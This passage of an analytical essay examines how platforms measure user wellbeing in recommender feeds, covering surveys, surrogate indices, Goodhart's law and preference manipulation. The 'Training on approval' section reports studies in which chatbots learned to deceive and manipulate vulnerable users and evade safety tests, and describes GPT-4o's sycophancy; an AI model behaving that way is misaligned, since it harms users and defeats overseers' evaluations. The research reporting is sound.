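The effect of a group of posts is easier to measure than the effect of one post. If posts from close friends make up a tenth of the feed and each does as much good as any other post, their combined effect is 0.006 SD, and a test of removing them would need about 436,000 people per group. A large platform could run a few such tests to learn whether friends' posts are good for people on average, but the tests wouldn't show whether Ana should see this friend's holiday photo tonight.

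Anderson and colleagues, writing about AI assistants, warn that when an outcome is delayed and rarely observed, training drifts towards signals that are immediate and plentiful. For a feed, those signals are clicks and seconds of viewing. To avoid this, a platform needs a substitute that it can measure sooner than wellbeing and that tracks wellbeing better than clicks do.

### Asking a few users and predicting the rest

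The most common substitute for a slow outcome is a survey answer about a single item. The platform asks a small share of users what they thought of a video, then trains a model to predict what everyone else would have said.

YouTube adopted this approach early, after finding that watch time was a poor guide to satisfaction. It asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the video gets four or five. A model predicts the missing ratings, and YouTube checks its predictions against real answers kept out of the training data. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", and YouTube's *Recommendations* page still lists satisfaction surveys as an input.

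For news and science videos, YouTube lets human evaluators' judgments of quality overrule predicted satisfaction ratings because, as it points out, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

Meta says its 2026 model for Reels, Facebook's short videos, learns from survey answers. Each day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It collects thousands of answers a day, on a scale from 1 to 5. It weights them to correct for who responds, then sorts them into two classes, match and no match. This small model learns to predict the class. Its inputs include the main ranking system's existing predictions about the user's behaviour, along with facts about the user and the video. These inputs exist for every pairing of a user with a video, so the model can estimate the probability of a match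 for any pairing, including the vast majority that no survey covered.

That probability becomes another input to the ranking score. Videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost, and those with a low predicted match move down. Meta also uses the predictions earlier, when the system gathers candidate videos.

The next table compares the survey model with the rule Meta had previously used to guess people's interests.

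| Test on survey answers | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Share of predicted matches that users called matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of users' matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the videos were matches, so always guessing "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The survey model is clearly more accurate than both, but it still misclassifies more than a quarter of videos.

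Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and engagement rose by 5.2%. This is good evidence that a model trained on sparse survey answers can change what people say about their feed. But Meta asked users whether videos matched their interests, and someone trying to stop gambling could truthfully say that betting videos do.

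### Correcting for who answers

People who answer surveys differ from those who ignore them. In an invented example, a platform asks equal numbers of light and heavy users whether they liked a video.

| | Light users | Heavy users | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Answered | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Said they liked it | 20 (40%) | 160 (80%) | 180 (72%) |

The raw figure of 72% is too high because heavy users are four times as likely to answer. To correct for this, the platform counts each light user's answer 20 times (1,000 ÷ 50) and each heavy user's 5 times (1,000 ÷ 200). The share who liked the video is then (20 × 20 + 160 × 5) ÷ 2,000, or 60%.

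This works only if the light users who answered resemble the light users who didn't. If people who are fed up with the feed skip the survey, weighting by age, country or hours of use won't make up for their missing answers. Corrected answers can still be useful. *USM* (2024) describes a survey model that corrects for response bias and was built to limit negative experiences. After the model launched, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

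A more basic difficulty is that surveys get few answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a survey on about 0.5% of views and that users click on fewer than 2% of those surveys, which gives less than one answer for every 10,000 views. In ordinary training, clicks and watch time would outweigh the answers, so Li and colleagues gave the answers their own small set of parameters within the ranking model. They then used these parameters to push the main model towards ranking satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones.

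Kuaishou asks its question only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that they have seen enough to judge. But this leaves out everyone who swiped away at once, presumably often because they disliked what they saw.

### What the surveys are checked against

A survey question needs checking too, and platforms tend to check it against behaviour. Li and colleagues found that people who said they were satisfied with a video also engaged with it more than they usually did, and took this as evidence that the question was valid. But they had introduced the survey because behaviour was a noisy and biased guide to satisfaction. Agreement with behaviour shows that the answers aren't random, but it can't show that they are right when they disagree with behaviour, which is when the survey is needed.

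Researchers at Meta compared three survey questions in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). They collected between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each question from people in 18 countries who had just seen a recommended video. They then built a model to predict whether a user would come back the next day, using the user's past behaviour and other data, and added each question's answers separately.

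The last two columns of the results table give the chance that the model rates a random person who returned as more likely to return than a random person who did not, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

| Question added to the model | Correct predictions | Ranking of returners, all users | Ranking of returners, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? (paraphrased) | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
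| "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. The answers to it contain information that clicks and likes don't, especially about users the platform has little data on.

It is less clear that the information concerns anything good for the user. Users predict whether they will come back, and the test is whether they do. Smokers could probably predict quite well whether they will buy another packet, even though smoking harms them. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user whose benefit from a session has fallen from 6 to 1 still opens the app. Of the three survey questions, the one about whether a video was worth the user's time comes closest to measuring benefit, but it added nothing to the prediction. A team that chose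 its questions by how well they predict next-day return would therefore drop the most relevant one.

Even when the goal is retention, predictive power is a poor basis for choosing a question, because answers that do little to predict whether a particular person will return can still help a platform choose videos that bring people back. The question about interests did not significantly improve predictions of who would return, but Meta says that retention rose when it used the question to rank Reels.

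To use the winning question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability $p$ that a user would say they were likely to return for more posts like a given video. The ranking score of a video then becomes

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } p > 0.76 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.38 \le p \le 0.76 \\ -\beta(0.38-p) & \text{if } p < 0.38 \end{cases}$$

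where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the boost and the penalty. The researchers chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the boosted videos would deserve it, and the lower one so that 60% of the demoted videos would. Videos in between keep their score because the model is too unsure about them.

In a 14-day experiment, this raised sessions per user by 0.03%. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, that is about one extra visit a year. Complaints changed more, with reported content falling by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. The drop in complaints is better evidence of a benefit than the extra visits, because it suggests people saw fewer things they objected to. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a two-week experiment and next-day returns cannot establish that users gain anything in the long run. To find out, a platform would have to rank posts by one question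 for some users and by another for the rest, then ask everyone about their lives months later.

### Estimating a slow outcome from early signs

Economists and medical researchers have a more formal way to avoid waiting, which is to measure an early stand-in, or surrogate, for the late outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, may use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early outcomes into one prediction of a late one.

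The method needs two sets of data. In the first, researchers have observed both the early signs $S$ and the slow outcome $Y$, but nobody need have tested anything. From these data they estimate the surrogate index, which is the average slow outcome among people with given early signs and given background characteristics $X$:

$$\mu(s,x) = E[Y \mid S=s, X=x]$$

The second set comes from a short experiment with the new feed, where only the early signs are available. The researchers calculate the index for each participant and compare the groups. If people were assigned to the feeds at random, the estimated effect on the slow outcome is

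$$E[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{new feed}] - E[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{old feed}]$$

Suppose a platform wants to know how a new feed will affect life satisfaction in six months. It surveyed users last year and learned how strongly mood and messages to friends predict later satisfaction. The figures below are invented, and all variables are measured in standard deviations.

| Early sign | Weight, from last year's users | Effect of new feed after a week | Contribution |
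|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Messages exchanged with friends | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.002 |
| Predicted effect on life satisfaction | | | 0.013 |

The calculation depends mainly on an assumption called surrogacy, which is that once we know people's early signs and background, knowing which feed they had doesn't help us predict the slow outcome. This fails if the feed affects satisfaction in a way the early signs don't capture. For instance, if the new feed keeps people up late, the damage may not show in the first week's mood or messages, and the estimate will miss it. Using more early signs makes the assumption more plausible, but a platform can't test it with these two sets of data, because neither records both the feed and the slow outcome.

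The method also assumes that early signs have the same relationship to the slow outcome in both sets of data. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that learns from informative adverts that clicks lead to purchases. If it then tests clickbait, clicks will rise and the index will predict more sales than actually occur. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error.

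Hidden differences between people cause a similar problem. Sociable people may exchange more messages and also be more satisfied with life, in which case part of the 0.10 in the table reflects their sociability rather than the effect of messages. A feed that got everyone to send more messages would then raise life satisfaction by less than the index predicts. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that, in the worst case, a change can increase short-term engagement while reducing long-term retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for cases with such hidden differences.

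Athey and colleagues tested their method on a California job-training programme run as a randomised experiment in four places. They set aside the long-term results from one place, Riverside, and tried to predict them from the first six quarters there, using the relationship between early and later employment in the other three. The prediction came close to the programme's actual effect over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement. The result is encouraging, but early employment resembles later employment much more than messages to friends resemble life satisfaction.

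### What platforms have learned about early signs

Companies already use early signs to predict one slow outcome, whether people will still be using the product in several months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities concluded from such work. The experts agreed that an effect rarely changes direction over time, and that the early version of an outcome is often the best predictor of its later version. For wellbeing, this would mean asking people about their wellbeing after a week rather than building an elaborate index from clicks.

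*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from the first 14 days of 200 Netflix experiments with the results after 63 days. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But agreement can be high simply because many tests show no clear effect at either point. The early data identified at most 79% of the changes that proved worth launching after 63 days.

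Sigerson and colleagues report that reversals, in which a change's long-term effect is the opposite of its short-term effect, are most common in a few areas, including content quality. When Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users, they were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube moved "trashy" and tabloid-style videos down, watch time was 0.5% lower than in the comparison group after three weeks but higher after three months. These reversals matter especially for wellbeing, because a platform that tried to improve it by showing better content could see engagement fall in a short test and give up too soon.

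The experts preferred to learn the weights from past experiments rather than from correlations between people. The platform would check, across many past changes to its feed, whether those that improved mood in the first week also improved satisfaction six months later. This requires at least as many long experiments as there are early signs to weight, and many platforms have too few to do this even for retention.

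It can also make an early sign seem to predict the outcome even when no feed had any effect. If one group in an experiment happens to contain more cheerful people, both its early and its late answers will be higher. One remedy is to split each experiment's participants randomly in two, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so that the same chance imbalance doesn't affect both.

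In its simplest form, a surrogate index is a weighted sum, like a ranking score. A platform could therefore score a post as 0.30 times its predicted effect on Ana's mood plus 0.10 times its predicted effect on her messages to friends. Recommenders usually predict what Ana will do after seeing a post, which can include sending messages she would have sent anyway. To measure the post's effect, the platform has to show it to some people at random and withhold it from others. This is feasible for quick outcomes. If a post raises the share of people who message a friend within the hour from 5% to 6%, a test needs about 8,100 people per group instead of 39 billion.

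### Inferring value from one trusted signal

A platform may also be able to use its existing logs, if they contain at least one action with a clear meaning. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this on Twitter's notifications, which recommended tweets to users. They couldn't directly observe whether a user valued a notification, so they treated each click or reply as some evidence of it. To interpret these actions, they relied on the "See less often" button, assuming that nobody who clicked it valued the notification. They call such a signal an anchor.

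An invented example shows how one button can reveal the meaning of the others. Suppose users value half of all notifications and never click "See less often" on those, but click it on 2% of the rest. If the button's use depends only on whether the user valued the notification, then for any other behaviour

$$P(\text{valued} \mid \text{behaviour}) = 1 - \frac{P(\text{"See less often"} \mid \text{behaviour})}{P(\text{"See less often"} \mid \text{not valued})}$$

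If users click the button on 0.2% of the notifications they retweet, a retweet implies a 1 − 0.2/2 = 90% chance that they valued the notification.

The formula fails when the other behaviour makes people more likely to use the button. People often open a notification to find out what it is, and only then decide that they want fewer like it. Suppose users have a 2% chance of clicking the button on an unwanted notification, and click it on 1.6% of the notifications they open. The formula gives a 1 − 1.6/2 = 20% chance that they valued what they opened. But if opening an unwanted notification raises the chance of clicking the button from 2% to 4%, the correct figure is 1 − 1.6/4 = 60%.

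Milli, Belli and Hardt ran into this problem with three days of data from millions of users. The table shows the estimated probability that a user valued a notification given each action, before and after they added a link between opening a notification and using the button to their model. Without information about the user's actions, the probability is 0.5.

| Action | Without the link | With the link |
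|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Following a link in the tweet | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.570 | 0.932 |

In the first version, watching a video counted as a sign that the user did *not* value it. The researchers reasonably rejected this version because its results made no sense, but this means their expectations about value helped determine the answer. They also had to assume that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen, so the new measure relies partly on trust in the old algorithm.

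The figure for replies looks doubtful in hindsight. X's former head of product later blamed the prediction of replies for much of the ragebait in people's feeds. Someone who enjoys arguing with a tweet has little reason to click "See less often", so this anchor would count the argument as valuable. Replies prompted by notifications may differ from those in the main feed, but wherever the method is used, it can only detect harm that makes people click the button.

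Milli, Belli and Hardt recommend comparing their measure with what users say they value, studying why people click what they click, and revising the measure if more users complain or leave. They rejected Twitter's "favourite" button as an anchor because people also used it to bookmark tweets or end conversations. A platform could choose another anchor, such as a button people press the next day to say they are glad they saw a post. Every other weight would then depend on how well that button indicated a benefit.

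### Having a language model rate posts

Language models have made it easy to score posts without data on users' behaviour. A platform describes a quality in words, has a model rate every post for it, and ranks posts by the ratings. This works even for posts that nobody has seen yet.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 19 basic values as the audit of X by Epstein and colleagues. A language model labels the values each post expresses, users say how much of each value they want to see, and the system combines the two into a score. In the next table, Ana wants more caring and independent thought and less dominance. The ratings, from 0 to 5, and her weights are invented.

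| Post | Caring (weight 1) | Independent thought (weight 0.5) | Dominance (weight −1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| An explainer on heat pumps | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| A politician's attack on opponents | 0 | 1 | 4 | −3.5 |

In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, the system re-ranked people's own X feeds. Participants could tell the new version from the original, though less well when they had adjusted several values at once. The new order had little in common with the old one. Across 188 feeds, the average correlation between the two orders (Kendall's τ) was 0.06, so about 53% of pairs of posts stayed in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from a random shuffle.

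These experiments show that people can recognise the values they asked for, but not that the posts benefited them. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, ranking posts higher when they showed qualities such as compassion had no detectable effect on wellbeing, though it changed only a small part of what people saw.

A rating describes the post, but the post's effect also depends on the reader. A model may correctly rate the long post by Ana's old friend, whose mother has just died, as sad and sincere. It could be the most important post Ana sees that week, but it might just depress a stranger. A platform could give the model information about Ana's friendships and goals and have it predict how much good the post would do her, but the prediction would be a guess until someone checked it against what happened to people like her.

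Ratings may be most useful for sorting posts into kinds that a platform can test. A language model could label posts as friends' news, practical lessons, political attacks and so on. The platform would then vary the share of each kind at random and ask users about their wellbeing months later. It could test several kinds on the same people if it varied each one independently. With about 436,000 people per group for a kind that makes up a tenth of the feed, the platform would set that kind's weight from its measured effect on wellbeing, and the language model would only have to classify the posts.

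### Sora's six-month test

When OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, in September 2025, it promised to judge the app's feed by a slow outcome. Users could instruct the feed in ordinary language, and the company said it would regularly poll them on their wellbeing and offer them the option of adjusting their feed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without Sora. If they didn't, he wrote, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed it would close the service.

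OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, just before the first users reached six months, and the app shut in April. The company gave no official reason. Altman told employees that closing Sora would free up resources for the next generation of AI models, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026). Constantin (2026) also reports in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that Sora used too much computing power. Downloads had also fallen from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*.

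None of these reports mentions results from the wellbeing polls, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any. There is also no sign that the six-month test influenced the decision.

The test would have been hard to apply anyway. Users know how their lives have gone with Sora but can only guess how they would have gone without it, and those who had already left might never have been asked. The app would also have passed if 51% of users gained slightly and 49% were much worse off, because the standard counts users rather than adding up benefits. OpenAI could not have used one result covering six months of viewing to decide which videos to show. It would have needed the regular polls, linked to what each person had recently watched.

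OpenAI could have made the test much stronger by admitting people at random from a waiting list and asking those still waiting the same questions about their lives. It may be able to do this later, since The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company intends to bring Sora back.

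## How would each measure be gamed once it became the target?

Suppose a platform finds a question that tracks its users' happiness well, trains a model to predict the answers, and ranks posts by the predictions. Posts that lead to better answers will rise in the feed, including some that make nobody happier. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy, where statistical patterns tended to collapse once governments relied on them for control. Goodhart's law now refers to several failures, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

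### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types of failure. The simplest is regressional. When a proxy is imperfect, the posts that score highest on it tend to be ones the platform has overrated. If a model predicts how satisfied Ana will be with each of a thousand posts, the top post is probably good, but probably not as good as its score suggests.

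An extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Among people who exchange 5 to 50 messages a day with friends, those who exchange more may be happier, but we could infer little from that about a feed that provokes 500 messages a day.

In a causal failure, the proxy and the target are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the target. Well-informed people may follow more news accounts because they are curious, and signing everyone up to ten news accounts won't make them more curious. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI models. Informative answers tend to be long, but rewarding length may only produce longer answers.

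Adversarial failures happen when other people exploit a measure for their own aims. If a platform promoted videos that viewers found uplifting, some creators would put kittens in danger so they could film themselves rescuing them.

### The best of a thousand posts

The first type can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Suppose the true value of posts to a user has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the proxy adds an independent error with a variance of 3. If both follow normal distributions, the expected value of a post with proxy score $P$ is

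$$E[\text{value} \mid P] = \frac{1}{1+3}\,P = \frac{P}{4}$$

The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The proxy has a variance of 4, and so a standard deviation of 2, which gives the top post a score of about 6.5. Its true value is about 1.6, whereas choosing with a perfect measure would have given a post worth 3.2.

The platform can correct its expectations by dividing every score by four. *Embedded Agency* (2019) regards regressional failure as the easiest type to beat because this kind of correction is possible. But dividing every score by the same number leaves the posts in the same order, so it doesn't recover the lost value. Correcting for noise improves the ranking only when some scores are noisier than others, for example because a new creator's posts have few ratings.

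In this example optimisation still does some good, because a post worth 1.6 is much better than an average one. That depends on the normal distribution. The last column of the next table uses errors with the same variance but heavier tails, meaning that most errors are small and a few are enormous. (They follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

| Posts to choose from | Value of top post, perfect measure | Value, normal errors | Value, heavy-tailed errors |
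|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 0.03 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, choosing from more posts makes the result worse, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. The top-scoring post out of a million is hardly better than one picked at random. The correlation between proxy and value across all posts is 0.5 in both columns, so a platform that checked only the correlation would not see the difference.

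Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are independent and have sufficiently heavier tails than the true value, hard selection eventually gains nothing. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a benign case in which the true value has the heavier tail, so optimisation stays useful. This might apply to a feed if a few posts did enormous good.

Optimizing for a proxy can also give worse results than choosing at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if the proxy's largest errors occur among the worst options, selecting strongly for high proxy scores can do unlimited harm. For example, a harmful post that promises a miracle cure might delight everyone who rates it that evening.

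Their rule of thumb for one heavy-tailed case is that picking only the top 1% by the proxy is safe if the proxy's correlation with the goal is about 0.99995. X keeps 50 of a few thousand candidate posts, which is almost as selective. The correlation mentioned earlier, between life satisfaction and predictions of it from people's Facebook posts, was about 0.33.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's other example is a toy feed. The simulated user has a fixed underlying taste, but their stated wishes drift towards whatever they have been shown. El-Mhamdi and Hoang compared 100,000 versions of an algorithm that adjusts to those wishes, scoring each version with a proxy that underestimated the drift. The proxy correlated with true satisfaction at 0.8, but the version with the best proxy score delivered a true satisfaction of only 986, when the best available was 56,539. They don't offer this as proof that real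 feeds behave the same way, but it shows that a correlation of 0.8 doesn't guarantee that the version with the best proxy score will satisfy users well.

Nobody seems to know how heavy the tails are for the measures a feed might use. Kwa and colleagues tested two models that score AI-written text and found mostly light tails. They point out that a bounded measure avoids the catastrophic case. An answer on a scale from 1 to 5 can't be wrong by more than 4, whereas a count of shares or seconds has no such limit. This is one good reason to prefer survey answers.

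### Changing the user instead of serving them

A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a toy news feed to find out when software does the latter. In their model, an article at the top of the feed always increases the user's interest in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often.

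Researchers trained some recommenders in the ordinary way and others with an extra step that repeatedly replaced the worst of 20 recommenders with copies of the best. The extra step made predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Each recommender was trained only to predict the next click, but the copying favoured those whose earlier choices had made their users predictable, so it rewarded influence over users. A company that tests many versions of its feed and keeps the best performers may reward influence in a similar way.

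Krueger and colleagues tried to remove this incentive by rotating recommenders among groups of users, so that no recommender would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in two simpler tests but not in the news feed.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever will be easy to satisfy. It scored each recommender's choices by the user's current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

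| What the recommender maximised | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' tastes toward ones that were easier to serve. The items users then chose had no value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

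Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that the algorithm would benefit from manipulating users, and real users may be harder to manipulate. The penalty also applies to every large change in taste, which is a drawback here because a feed that makes people more knowledgeable will often have to change what interests them. If Ana's Portuguese lessons lead her to love Portuguese novels, the feed would be penalized for moving her away from her original tastes.

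### Training on approval

A system can also learn which users will approve of harmful responses. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most approved of sensible advice, but some approved of being encouraged to give in. Even when only 2% of users wanted encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify them from information about their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

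Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data to the training improved the test scores but barely reduced the behaviour, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about failed travel bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

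The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers designed the vulnerable ones to be gullible. But a recommender usually has years of data on each user's behaviour to help it identify who is vulnerable, far more than a chatbot can gather from a short description.

OpenAI had a related failure with real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company had already admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy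 in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the sycophancy. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive numbers. A thumbs-up and an answer to a survey about a video are both honest reports of a moment's satisfaction, so a feed that ranks by survey answers could fail in the same way. An A/B test that measures success with the same survey would not detect the failure.

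### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

The best-documented case of creators adapting to a wellbeing measure began in January 2018, when Facebook said its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". Users had complained that posts from businesses and the media were crowding out their friends' posts. Facebook surveyed people about what they found meaningful, and its researchers cited studies that linked passive scrolling to feeling worse and exchanges with close friends to feeling better. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. By industry standards, this was a serious attempt to optimise for something other than viewing time.

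Facebook put this into practice with a points system. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, a like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare for 5, and a substantial comment for 30. The system also adjusted the points for how close the two people were. Before that adjustment, four substantial comments outweighed a hundred likes, whether the comments were affectionate or furious. The studies had been about exchanges between friends, but strangers arguing under a news story also earned points.

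Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a divisive post about things white people say had spread widely while gentler material spread poorly. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had turned to attacks because attacks now spread further. Staff at one Polish party estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

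Staff proposed fixes, and in spring 2020 Facebook reduced the boost for posts likely to be reshared many times, but only for civic and health content. An internal memo from the same year reported that Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it materially reduced the meaningful social interactions metric, even though the change might have served the metric's original purpose.

The emoji reactions had a similar history. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook's data scientists had in 2019 linked the angry reaction to misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook cut the reaction's weight in its ranking in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before.

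Facebook replied that the 2018 change favoured conversations between friends and family, as its name suggested. It said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, one of its engineering executives, said that people would find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

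The reply about divisions is partly fair. The leaked documents show what creators said and which posts spread, but they include no experiment on whether the change made users happier or unhappier. Removing a gamed signal can also have drawbacks. In an experiment during the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. Those users saw less content from untrustworthy sources, but they also saw less political news and knew less about the news as a result. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

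### Users and product teams

Users also respond to measures. In 2024, Sarah Cen and colleagues reported that nearly half of the people they surveyed adjust their behaviour to influence what an algorithm shows them. Some ignore posts they like, for fear of being shown too many similar ones. This is reasonable, but it makes a click or a skip harder to interpret. Survey answers could become less reliable too. If people learned that reporting a bad week got them fewer adverts, more of them would report one, whether or not it was true.

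Product teams can game a measure more subtly, because they decide how to word a question, when to ask it, whom to count and when to stop a test. They can also distort a measure without dishonesty, by trying many changes and keeping whichever seem to work. Suppose a team tests 20 changes that have no effect, and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.975^{20}$, or 40%. If one does, the team will launch it and report a gain in wellbeing. This is regressional failure again, but in selecting changes to the feed instead of posts.

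### How each of the four aims could go wrong

The table gives a plausible proxy for each aim, the easiest way to raise that proxy without achieving the aim, and a sign that this has happened.

| Aim | Likely proxy | Cheapest way to raise it | Sign that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happier | Life satisfaction question in the app | Ask after cheerful posts | No rise in answers collected away from the app |
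| Better liked | Average rating from contacts | Ask only close friends, or have users trade high ratings | No rise in ratings from randomly chosen contacts |
| More intelligent | Short reasoning test in the app | Offer practice on the same kinds of puzzle | No gain on unfamiliar kinds of problem |
| More knowledgeable | Share of quiz questions answered correctly | Show the answers just before the quiz | Scores fall on new questions or a month later |

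Most of these tricks can arise without anyone planning them. A ranking model trained to predict quiz scores will rank posts containing the answers highly, because seeing those posts predicts high scores. Puzzles that resemble the test will look highly educational, since people gain several IQ points just from having taken a similar test before.

Happiness may be the hardest measure to protect, because the person being measured also sets the scale. A feed could raise Ana's life satisfaction score by showing her people whose lives are much worse than hers. She might feel grateful and really be happier, or she might only have changed her idea of what an 8 on the scale means. Asking her at home would not show which. A platform could ask her to rate the same invented person's life before and after the feed changes. If that rating rises as much as her rating of her own life, her scale has probably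 moved.

One person would find it difficult to fake ratings from contacts, but two can do it easily by working together. If Ana and Ben agree to give each other 10, both appear better liked. The platform could look for pairs whose ratings of each other rise suddenly at the same time, but two people who have just become good friends would look the same. The platform would do better to keep the ratings secret and attach no reward to them, which rules out showing users their score.

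Tests of knowledge and intelligence have the advantage that someone can write new questions, whose answers creators can't leak in advance. But experts have to keep writing questions and checking how hard they are.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

A measure can mislead a platform even when nobody tries to game it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment from spring 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The company had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For eight days, it slightly boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and stopped the boost for each user once they had been shown one of the videos.

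In a sample of 200,000 people, 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. A team judged by how many people received one would have reported a success, even though late-night use was 14.75% higher and total use 2.18% higher in the treated group than in the control group. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think that some users watched the campaign's celebrities with interest, and that the recommender treated this as a sign of their preferences and changed their feeds accordingly. Over the following eight weeks, games took up a 3.9% larger share of the treated group's recommendations than of the control group's, while the share for books was 2.4% smaller and for current affairs 1.3% smaller. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's boost did not affect, stayed the same, as did total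 use among people who never opened the app at night.

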